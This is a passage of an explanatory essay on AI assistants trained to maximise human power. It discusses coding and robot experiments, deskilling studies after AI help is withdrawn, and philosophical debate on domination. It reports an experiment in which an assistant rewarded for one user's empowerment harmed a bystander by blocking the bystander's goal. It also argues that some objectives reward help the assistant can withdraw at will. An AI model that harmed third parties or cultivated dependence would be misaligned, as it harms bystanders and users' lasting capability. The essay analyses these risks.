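| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Its suggestions had an acceptance rate 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the other assistant's, though people still rejected more than nine in ten. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, people accepted only about 17 of them on average, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. People seem to have liked Empower partly because it interrupted them less.

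The code that a programmer accepts stays in the file after the assistant is gone, but the study can't show how well the same people would write their next program alone. Everyone first worked alone for 25 minutes and then returned to the same problem, so any later improvement could have come from practice, the assistant, or both. A final stage on a new problem, without an assistant, would have helped to separate these effects.

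Empower might do well in such a test because it leaves the decisions to the programmer, who keeps practising the part of the job that needs judgement. But a beginner may need to write a lot of routine code before it becomes obvious.

#### The simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues also ran 554 competitive programming problems with language models simulating the programmer. The simulated programmer could write ten tokens at a time, then accept or reject a suggestion. With Gemma 3 27B as the programmer and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6 per cent of the problems after the assistant received Empower training. The best alternative in that comparison, training the assistant on the next 20 tokens whatever they were, reached 7.0 per cent.

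The abstract gives an average improvement of 192 per cent over a trained baseline. Across the six pairings of programmer and assistant in the full results, Empower's average advantage over the 20-token training works out at about 107 per cent. Empower solved the most problems in every pairing.

The experiment has no result for the simulated programmer working alone, so its results can be used to rank the assistants but not to measure a dependence gap. Gemma, the model simulating the programmer, was larger than any of the assistants and might have solved more problems without them.

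A second score in the same experiment accounts for effort. A correct program scores lower if the programmer had to read or write more, and each token written counts five times as much as a token read. This makes sense for a programmer in a hurry, but it counts everything people write themselves against the score, even when they would learn from writing it.

### The robot that unlocks a door and moves aside

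Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 measure of power in a small grid world. A simulated human is behind a locked door and can't open it, but a robot can fetch a key. Every open cell counts as a possible goal.

In training, the robot first learned how the human would try to reach each cell, then learned its own policy with a reward that depended only on the human's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the human's way. Nobody had programmed this sequence or rewarded the robot for the individual steps.

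The open door is a durable option. Once the robot has stepped aside, the human could reach the same cells even if the robot broke down, so the dependence gap at that point is zero.

However, the robot had no way to help that it could later withdraw. It couldn't carry the human or offer to open the door on request, and standing in the passage would only have blocked it. The robot would have unlocked the door whether its objective valued durable options or ignored durability, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two objectives.

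A small change would separate the two objectives. Suppose the door springs shut unless the robot keeps pressing a button, but the robot could instead spend ten steps fetching a wedge to hold it open. Suppose also that there are 8 cells on the human's side and 24 beyond the door. Ignoring delay, the human has log₂ 8 = 3 bits while the door is shut and log₂ 32 = 5 bits while it is open.

| What the robot does | Steps 1–10 | Afterwards | If the robot then breaks down |
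|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pressing the button | 5 bits | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| Fetches the wedge | 3 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |

As with cutting keys, the slower, durable option never makes up its early loss, so Heitzig and Potham's objective favours the button. The robot would have stayed at the button for good, but the human would still have reached every cell, so someone who looked only at the human's success would have rated both experiments equally.

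### Losses that the score leaves out

An assistant can also raise one person's score at another's expense. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; later revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*) adds a bystander to the user's grid world. The researchers rewarded the assistant only for the user's empowerment. After training, they measured how much influence the bystander lost compared with a no-help baseline, in which the assistant moved at random.

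Across 400 randomly generated layouts, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then moved onto the goal and stayed there.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of these, the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's influence. The new assistant increased it in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

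This evidence is about bystanders, and it doesn't show that the user would be worse off after the assistant left. But the two faults are similar, because the reward counts only one person's empowerment while the assistant is active, so losses to other people and later losses don't lower it. The harm to bystanders can also remain after the user's gains have disappeared. For example, a box that the assistant leaves in a narrow passage still blocks a bystander who can't move it.

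The study's method would also work for testing withdrawal. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on one quantity and then measured another that its reward left out. Researchers could likewise freeze the trained assistant in the middle of a run and calculate what the user can still reach.

### Which designs are exposed?

The table sets out what would remain in each experiment if the assistant stopped, and whether the person ever worked without it.

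| Experiment | Who received the help | What would remain | Work without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, blocks | Simulated person | The cleared path | None |
| Du and colleagues, lander | 20 people | None of the steadying | Practice beforehand |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, *Overcooked* | Simulated cook | Food already in the pots | None |
| Ellis and colleagues, coding | 18 people | The accepted code | 25 minutes beforehand |
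| Heitzig and Potham, locked door | Simulated human | The open door | The robot stands aside at the end |

Heitzig and Potham's objective is fully exposed to this fault because it computes human power on the assumption that the robot keeps following its policy. Their robot left a lasting option only because the grid offered no other way to help. Effective empowerment also depends on what the robot is doing at the time, but in the block world the help lasts because moved blocks stay where they are. In *Overcooked*, most of the help lasts only while the assistant keeps providing it.

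Du and colleagues measure human power with random simulations. This measure gives some protection against the fault, at least in the lander game, where the task made it possible to withdraw the help.

It is harder to tell whether Empower has this fault. Its training rule doesn't include a prediction of future help, so it doesn't reward the assistant for making itself necessary, but it also doesn't reward the assistant for leaving programmers more capable. If the assistant were withdrawn, the code in the file would remain. Whether the programmer's skill would remain too can't be learned from a rule for choosing the length of a suggestion, because that depends on people.

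## What happens to people when an AI assistant is taken away?

People who lose an AI assistant lose its help, and they may also be less able than if they had never had it. Researchers have begun to test for this by letting people work with an AI system, taking it away, and comparing their results afterward with those of unassisted work.

Nobody trained the assistants in these studies to maximise human power. Most of them answer questions or give hints, and one marks suspicious spots on a video screen. The studies therefore can't show whether a power-maximising assistant would choose to help in ways that wear down people's skills. But they do show how people respond when something else does the work, and people should respond the same way to a power-maximising assistant, because someone who stops practising fractions gets rusty whatever the assistant was trained to do.

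### Three experiments that removed the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, one group had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and the solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. The researchers had told the AI group that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, but not which ones.

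Participants weren't penalized for wrong answers, and their pay didn't depend on their score. They could also skip a problem by pressing a button, and Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections. The third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test, with five questions before the chatbot was removed and three after. The table gives the share of the last three problems that people solved or skipped.

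| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The group with the chatbot had solved more of the earlier fraction problems than the other group and skipped fewer. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the repeated experiment.

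Skipped problems count as unsolved, and they account for roughly half of the AI group's shortfall in each experiment. In the first experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 17 percentage points lower, with nine points from extra skips and eight from extra wrong answers.

The 17-point difference is probably an overestimate. To ensure everyone could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group. The exclusions therefore tended to remove weak participants from the control group but leave them in the AI group.

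The repeated experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before anyone had help, and keeping only people who solved at least one. The two groups then lost similar shares of their members (11.7 and 12.9 per cent). The control group also got a sidebar, with worked solutions it had already seen, so that both groups would have something taken away. The difference in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller figure is a better estimate of the effect on fractions, and is still a noticeable loss from a session of about 15 minutes.

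The control group probably did better partly because it had more practice. One of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one, which gave people who had solved it themselves an advantage over those who had copied the answer. The chatbot may have only replaced practice that would have improved people's ability, without damaging the ability they already had. This missed practice counts as a loss if chatbot users are compared with people who never had help, but it might not if they are compared with their own earlier ability.

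We can express the loss in bits by assuming that all of a person's goals depend on the skill, so that all their capabilities fall in the same proportion. Multiplying every C by r changes power by ζ log₂ r. With ζ = 2, the change in the repeated experiment is 2 × log₂ (0.71/0.77), a loss of about 0.23 bits, and the loss in the reading experiment is about 0.46 bits. Most people have many goals that don't involve fractions, so their actual loss would be much smaller.

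#### Would a power-maximising assistant notice?

The chatbot in the sidebar is much like an assistant that opens any door on request. Heitzig and Potham's objective would count every problem a participant could solve with the chatbot as part of the participant's own power, and the later loss wouldn't lower the score.

The loss would be hard to measure, even for a designer who wanted to count it. An assistant can detect whether someone still has their keys, but the participants in these experiments lost nothing visible. They made more mistakes and gave up sooner. An assistant would have to update its model of the person to reflect this. If the model were fixed, the assistant would overestimate the person's unassisted power.

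Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Quick answers may change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes unaided work feel harder. People who never struggle with a problem may also fail to discover what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation. They measured performance only immediately after the chatbot was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or whether months of use would make it worse.

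### Does the kind of help matter?

In the repeated fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| Main use of the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Hints or explanations | 27% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Didn't use it | 12% | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The control group solved 0.77 of the problems and skipped 0.07, so the loss was concentrated among people who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues warn that the pattern isn't necessarily causal, so it doesn't establish that copying causes the loss or that hints are harmless. People who ignored the chatbot did much better than the control group despite having no more help, probably because they were more able or more determined to begin with. The pretest found no significant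 differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and could easily have missed some.

A school experiment avoided this problem by assigning students to different kinds of help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot in mathematics lessons for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a scientific journal published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

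One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers set up the other as a tutor that gave hints without giving away the answer. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports these results, compared with students who practised without AI:

| Version | Practice problems solved | Score on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

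Because the researchers decided who got which version, this is much better evidence that the kind of help matters. It also shows that results achieved with help can be misleading. Anyone who looked only at the practice problems would have thought that both versions worked and that the tutor taught students a great deal. Both made students look far more capable than they were alone, but only the ordinary chatbot left them worse off than if they had practised without it.

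The students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. An assistant that relied on people's opinions of its help could therefore miss the loss.

Some help does leave people more able. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help with algebra and statistics. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the difference between the two hint groups wasn't significant.

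#### Making help cost something

Another way to change how people use help is to charge for it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studied 124 people who solved logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again.

During the middle phase, one group had no AI. The other two could click a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, show the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Participants could work out the sixth position from the other five, so five clicks gave a complete solution if none repeated an object. Those clicks deducted a total of 0.5 points at the lower rate and 0.9 at the higher one.

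| Group | Gain in correct placements a minute, first phase to last | Seconds per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 | 92 |
| High-priced help | 1.66 | 87 |
| Low-priced help | 1.32 | 112 |

Every group improved, but the group with cheap help improved least. Wu and colleagues assigned the prices at random, so these figures are the study's causal evidence, but they are fairly weak. The difference in improvement between cheap help and no AI is significant only by a loose standard (one-sided, p < 0.10). The cheap-help group did take significantly longer on each puzzle at the end, but was no more accurate.

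In the study, people who had asked for help at least once later placed 3.42 objects a minute correctly, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The second group includes 42 people who had no AI to ask and 33 who could have asked but didn't. People who find puzzles hard are likely to ask for more help, so the help may explain only part of the difference.

How long people thought before asking for help seems to matter more than how often they asked. Among people with similar starting ability, those who spent a larger share of the middle phase working independently improved more, while asking more or less often made no clear difference. This fits the Turkish result, although here the participants chose how long to think.

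Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final speed from their speed in the middle phase. The predictions were too high by 0.22 placements a minute for people who had used the AI and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. An assistant that estimated a person's unassisted power from their work together could overestimate it in the same way.

### Do experienced professionals lose skill?

Students and puzzle-solvers are still learning, so help can cost them practice that they need. Professionals might instead lose a skill they already have.

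Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days.

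The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The apparent loss on days without the software is therefore almost as large as the expected gain on days with it.

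The comparison was not randomised, so something else may also have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's review of the study, points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking and that the patients differed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

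The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

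| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before they had it. The less experienced doctors did significantly better while they had the software, but almost none of that gain remained after removal when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

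The Norwegian doctors gave up the software completely, while the Polish doctors kept using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might lose skill while they use the software and regain it after they stop. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the software, since it hadn't improved their results.

The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a modest loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors runs from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was taken away. That group also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

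Training with the software might even help doctors work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with it and three who had not. In their first 1,000 examinations each without AI, the doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others. They also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because the software's alerts had taught them to be thorough. But with only three doctors in each group and no random assignment, the results may simply reflect differences between the individual doctors.

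The evidence that experienced professionals lose skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence that learners miss out on practice.

### Reliance in real conversations

Experiments can't show how many people already depend on an assistant in everyday life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest for several patterns, including "reliance and dependency". To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

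Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own account of the study:

| Level of reliance | Typical signs | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without it, and distress when it is unavailable | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | Inability to function without it | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe reliance is rare, but one in 2,500 conversations is still 40,000 a day for a service that handles 100 million, the daily volume Sharma and colleagues use in their own illustrations.

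In the severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even to decide whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about reaching their message limit or losing a conversation. In about a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, the person's other sources of support were absent, estranged, or rejected by the person. These people would have the least to fall back on if the service stopped.

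The study rates individual conversations and can't follow a person from one to the next. It also didn't test what happens when people lose access to Claude, so worries about message limits are only weak evidence of what a withdrawal would do. The screening could miss a programmer who can no longer work without Claude, because all of their conversations might be technical.

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, this person has lost no power as long as they can still understand their situation and act on their values. On the goal-counting measure, the person has lost unassisted power, because they can no longer find some places without GPS. How much this loss matters depends largely on how likely the GPS is to fail.

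### When the provider ends the service

AI services sometimes end, usually by the company's decision and rarely by the AI's. Courts and governments can also intervene. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

In February 2025 the American company Humane gave owners of its AI Pin, a wearable voice assistant, ten days' notice that it would switch off the servers. Once it did, the pin could no longer make calls or answer questions. It could still show its battery level, and owners kept any photos and notes they had downloaded before the shutdown.

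In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model, with GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they thought of the old model as a companion, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers choose it again. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users kept their accounts and past conversations, and newer models could do most of the same work, so someone who used GPT-4o to write emails lost very little power. But a newer model might not replace what users attached to GPT-4o's manner lost.

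In October 2025, Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats, while adults could carry on. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company reported that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to a court's approval. Character.AI says that the service will keep running and that users' data will go with it, except for the accounts and data of people under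 18. Adults should therefore keep the service, under an owner they didn't choose, if the court approves the sale.

Heitzig and Potham's calculation leaves out endings such as the assistant's maker running out of money, which could happen even if the assistant was designed to help someone indefinitely.

Advance notice can reduce the loss by giving people time to turn options that can be taken away into ones that last. Humane's customers had ten days to download their photos, which is enough time to save files but probably not to relearn a skill.

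## Does an option count as power if someone else can withdraw it?

Heitzig and Potham's objective counts a door that the assistant will open on request as part of the person's power. Political philosophers have argued since the 1990s about a similar question, whether a slave is free if the master never interferes. Some hold that the slave is unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. Others hold that the slave's freedom depends on how likely the master is to interfere.

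Their argument is about freedom, which differs from power in bits. But both sides have to decide how much to count an option that exists only because someone else allows it, and their answers lead to different scores for an assistant.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls his view of freedom "republican", after the Roman republic. Isaiah Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors the person doesn't want to use. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close a door at will. If there is one, people go through by permission, even if the doorkeeper never stops anyone.

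Pettit calls this kind of power *domination*. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes his 1996 definition, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. For Pettit, freedom is *non-domination*, so a slave with a kind master is still not free.

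An assistant that stops helping takes away only options that people lacked before it came, so it isn't quite like a doorkeeper, who closes doors that would otherwise be open. But Pettit's theory also covers people who control something they themselves provide. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the example of an employer who can fire staff for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets them all speak freely, they still speak by permission, because the employer could take away their jobs.

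Help can give an assistant the same hold over people. If all 4 bits of someone's power depend on the assistant, it could threaten to withdraw them in response to anything else the person does. The dependence gap measures how much power the assistant could threaten to withdraw.

Pettit treats the power to withdraw an option as most serious when it affects the *basic liberties*, which people need in order to live well in their society, such as speaking their minds or changing jobs. His eyeball test is that these liberties should be protected well enough for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People would have little reason to fear an assistant that might stop recommending films, but more reason to fear one that pays their bills and might stop because of what they wrote.

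### How likely is the master to interfere?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think an older idea of freedom, the absence of prevention by other people, already explains what is wrong with having a master. As part of their case, Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, measures a person's freedom by the sets of options they can use together or one after another. A slave may be able to disobey or to go to market, but if the master locks up slaves who disobey, she can't disobey and then go to market.

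Suppose the assistant in the corridor with 15 locked rooms opens any room on request but will stop helping for good if the person enters room 7. The person can still reach any room from the corridor, so their power is 4 bits, as before. But if they want to visit all 15, they must leave room 7 until last, which rules out 14 of every 15 possible orders. If the list of goals names only single rooms, the power measured in the corridor doesn't reflect this loss. To measure it, the designer would also have to list sequences of rooms as goals.

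The other part is that a possible interference reduces freedom in proportion to how likely it would be *if the person tried the action* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018, *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*). This condition deals with the slave who avoids trouble by flattering her master. She may never suffer any interference, but she would if she stopped, so she is less free than she looks.

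On this view, a master who would never interfere takes away very little freedom. Carter and Shnayderman think such masters hardly exist. The master would have to choose to keep someone a slave and yet be extremely unlikely to interfere with her whatever she did, to sell her, or to die without arranging for her release. Kramer describes a recluse who is strong enough to exploit the neighbours but firmly unwilling to, and thinks it distorts the situation to say that the recluse severely limits their freedom.

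Carter and Shnayderman also argue that the opposing view has an implausible consequence. If the mere possibility of interference makes a slave completely unfree, then a slave with a cruel master is no less free than a slave with a kind one.

Pettit replies by distinguishing power that someone already has from power that someone might acquire. People should worry about power that might arise only in proportion to how likely it is. But when another agent already has power over them, they can also object to living under that agent's control, however unlikely the agent is to use it.

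The recluse already has the power, so the two sides still disagree about that case. For an AI assistant, the probability view has a practical weakness, because somebody has to estimate the probability. The recluse's neighbours have years of evidence about someone who will be much the same tomorrow, but a company can replace an assistant with a new version overnight or sell it to an owner with other plans.

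Carter (2008) asks in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* whether the two views often agree because they describe the same thing, or because domination and likely interference tend to occur together. If the second is true, what people have learned from human masters may not apply well to machines.

### Freedom as independence

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, take a position between the two. They agree with Pettit that freedom must be robust, meaning that constraints must be absent in nearby possible situations as well as the actual one. But they count all such constraints, while republicans count only arbitrary ones, which the people affected can't check. List and Valentini think counting only arbitrary constraints makes freedom depend on moral judgements. Pettit denies this, arguing that "arbitrary" just means "unchecked".

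Suppose a law under proper democratic control requires the assistant to keep room 9 locked because it contains dangerous chemicals. On Pettit's view, this law doesn't dominate anyone, but List and Valentini hold that it takes away some freedom, perhaps with good reason. List and Valentini's approach suits a measure of power better in this respect, because the person can't get into room 9 whatever the reason for the lock.

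Carter and Shnayderman object that under this definition nobody is ever free. They imagine a man, Mark, whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. She almost certainly won't, but only her own decision prevents her, and the same is true of the kindly master. Pettit can answer that she couldn't do it with impunity, because the law would punish her. List and Valentini can't use this answer, because they have dropped the condition it relies on. They allow freedom to come in degrees, but Carter and Shnayderman reply that Mark would then have as little freedom as the slave.

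In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) also concludes that freedom as independence is impossible. Moen allows that republican freedom might be possible, but finds its requirement of protection too vague to tell.

A measure that considers only what is possible also misses differences between people. Carter and Shnayderman compare two people living under the US Patriot Act, which widened the government's security powers. Joe works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan studying nuclear physics. The government could use its powers against either of them, but is much more likely to use them against Musa. Likewise, an assistant that often refused one group of users and rarely refused another would get the same score for both groups.

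### From two views of freedom to two scores

Each view suggests a different way to calculate C(s, g), the chance that a person in situation s reaches goal g. Write C(s, g | π) for that chance when the assistant follows policy π. The probability view supports an average over the policies it might follow, weighted by how likely each one is:

C(s, g) = P(π₁) × C(s, g | π₁) + P(π₂) × C(s, g | π₂) + …

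The republican view supports the lowest value among all the policies that the assistant could adopt at will:

C(s, g) = min C(s, g | π)

Heitzig and Potham's objective amounts to taking the average while treating the assistant as certain to keep its present policy.

The table shows both calculations for the corridor, with ζ = 2 and no delay. For plan B, we assume the assistant has already cut the three keys and can't take them back.

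| Chance that the assistant refuses | Plan A, average | Plan A, worst case | Plan B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't refuse | 4 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| 1% | 3.97 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 10% | 3.72 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 50% | 2.25 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

On average, plan A is worth more than plan B until the chance of refusal passes about 55 per cent. In the worst case, plan A is worth nothing if the assistant can refuse, and plan B would also be worth nothing if the assistant could also take the keys back.

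Scoring power by the worst case has the flaw that Carter and Shnayderman found in the republican view of slavery. It gives the same score to an assistant that has opened every door for ten years and one that has never opened any. Scoring by the average avoids this, but it gives the person almost full credit for options that the assistant could withdraw at will.

Both calculations differ from unassisted power, which is the same whether the assistant refuses to help or has a flat battery. Pettit would distinguish these cases, because a flat battery reduces what a person can do but doesn't dominate them, since it isn't an act of anyone's will.

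### Electricity, insulin and roads

Nearly everything people can do depends on someone else. A person with type 1 diabetes stays alive because other people make and deliver insulin. Most city dwellers would struggle without electricity, and few people build the roads they travel on. Even the keys in plan B stop working if the building's owner changes the locks. If options that someone else could withdraw didn't count as power, a surgeon in a modern city might be rated less powerful than a hermit who grows their own food.

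Kramer makes the same objection to the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds's account of freedom. Simmonds holds that freedom depends partly on whether a person's options are subject to someone else's will. Kramer replies that government officials acting together could take any opportunity away from anyone, by killing that person if necessary, so on Simmonds's account nobody living under a government is free to do anything. Kramer also asks whether professional baseball players are unfree to play for their teams, since the owners could drop them.

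Given this objection, a measure of power can't credit people only with what they could do if everyone else stopped helping. Heitzig and Potham's measure already accounts for how other people are likely to behave, so a pharmacist's cooperation counts towards a patient's power. To be consistent, a designer who leaves out the assistant's cooperation has to explain why it differs from the pharmacist's.

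People can need things and still be free. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) discusses whether needing oxygen makes people unfree. Pettit's theory implies that it doesn't, because nobody controls the air. Pettit prefers the old word "independency" because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency. Needing insulin doesn't by itself put someone under another person's power, but it would if only one person sold it and could refuse them at will.

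#### Several suppliers

If three pharmacies each have a 10 per cent chance of refusing a patient, and they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is one in a thousand. The patient also does well on the republican test, because no single pharmacy can take the option away.

The pharmacies could agree among themselves to refuse. Niko Kolodny, a critic of the republican view, argues that if such possibilities counted as domination, no one could escape it, since enough people acting together could overpower anyone. Pettit replies that people who might form a group are not yet an agent with power over anyone. They become one when each knows the others would back them up, as the customers do in a café full of hostile racists.

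Having several assistants helps only if they are independent of each other. If three assistants run on one company's model, that company can withdraw all of them, and a single fault can stop them all. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three at once may then be much closer to 10 per cent than to the one in a thousand expected if they were independent.

#### Enforceable rights

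Rights stop a supplier from withdrawing an option with impunity. Pettit's list of useful protections includes workplace and consumer law, and laws that let people protect themselves by divorcing, joining a union or suing. An employer who needs a good reason to dismiss employees has much less control over what they say.

Kramer's point about officials applies here too, because a right is worth little unless officials are willing to enforce it. Depending on a court is still better than depending on a supplier if the court is separate from the supplier and answers to the public. But if judges and police relied on the same assistant as everyone else, they might be unable to act against it. A right to continued service also helps little when the company has no money or the machine has broken.

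#### The cost of leaving

Kolodny thinks that unequal power is less objectionable when the weaker person can easily escape it. We can measure how easy that is by comparing the power the person has when using the assistant with the power they would have under the next best arrangement. If a rival would open 14 of the 15 rooms, the person loses log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits, by changing assistants. If there is no rival and they have no keys, they lose all 4 bits by leaving.

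An assistant that was easy to leave in the first month may be hard to leave after five years if its users have lost skills they no longer practise.

#### A single dominant assistant

With a single dominant assistant, all these protections can fail at once. The user has no rival to turn to, the people who should enforce the user's rights may depend on the assistant themselves, and a user who leaves loses almost everything. Electricity is then a poor comparison, because customers can sue a power company and it can't cut off houses at will.

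Pettit gives a closer example, the lifesavers a town hires to watch its beach. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the people on the beach. Yet their help would still be real, since people could swim more safely than if nobody were on watch. The options an assistant keeps open likewise add to what a person can do, so a measure of power should include them. But a single total that combines them with all other options doesn't show how much of the person's power one agent could remove.

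### How writers on AI use these ideas

Hamilton applies Pettit's theory to the algorithms behind social media and online advertising. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window, because otherwise advertisements for rings might appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithm could do, even though it hasn't stopped him from doing anything. The inconvenience is small, and he can still buy the ring. Hamilton worries more that users can't hold the companies to account, partly because the companies work across borders and change their products faster than governments can respond.

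Hamilton also discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate people because algorithms have no will. Sparks and Jayaram think automated decisions could reduce domination by leaving less to officials' discretion. But they accept that a bank's lending algorithm might carry out the will of the people who made it, unless customers can challenge its decisions.

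The argument is less convincing for an assistant that makes plans. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of them. He applies this test to people and organisations, but a robot that works out how to fetch a key and unlock a door seems to pass it too, and the robot's owner would pass even if the robot didn't.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on Amartya Sen's capability approach. They describe what a person manages to do or be as

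b = f(x; s, c)

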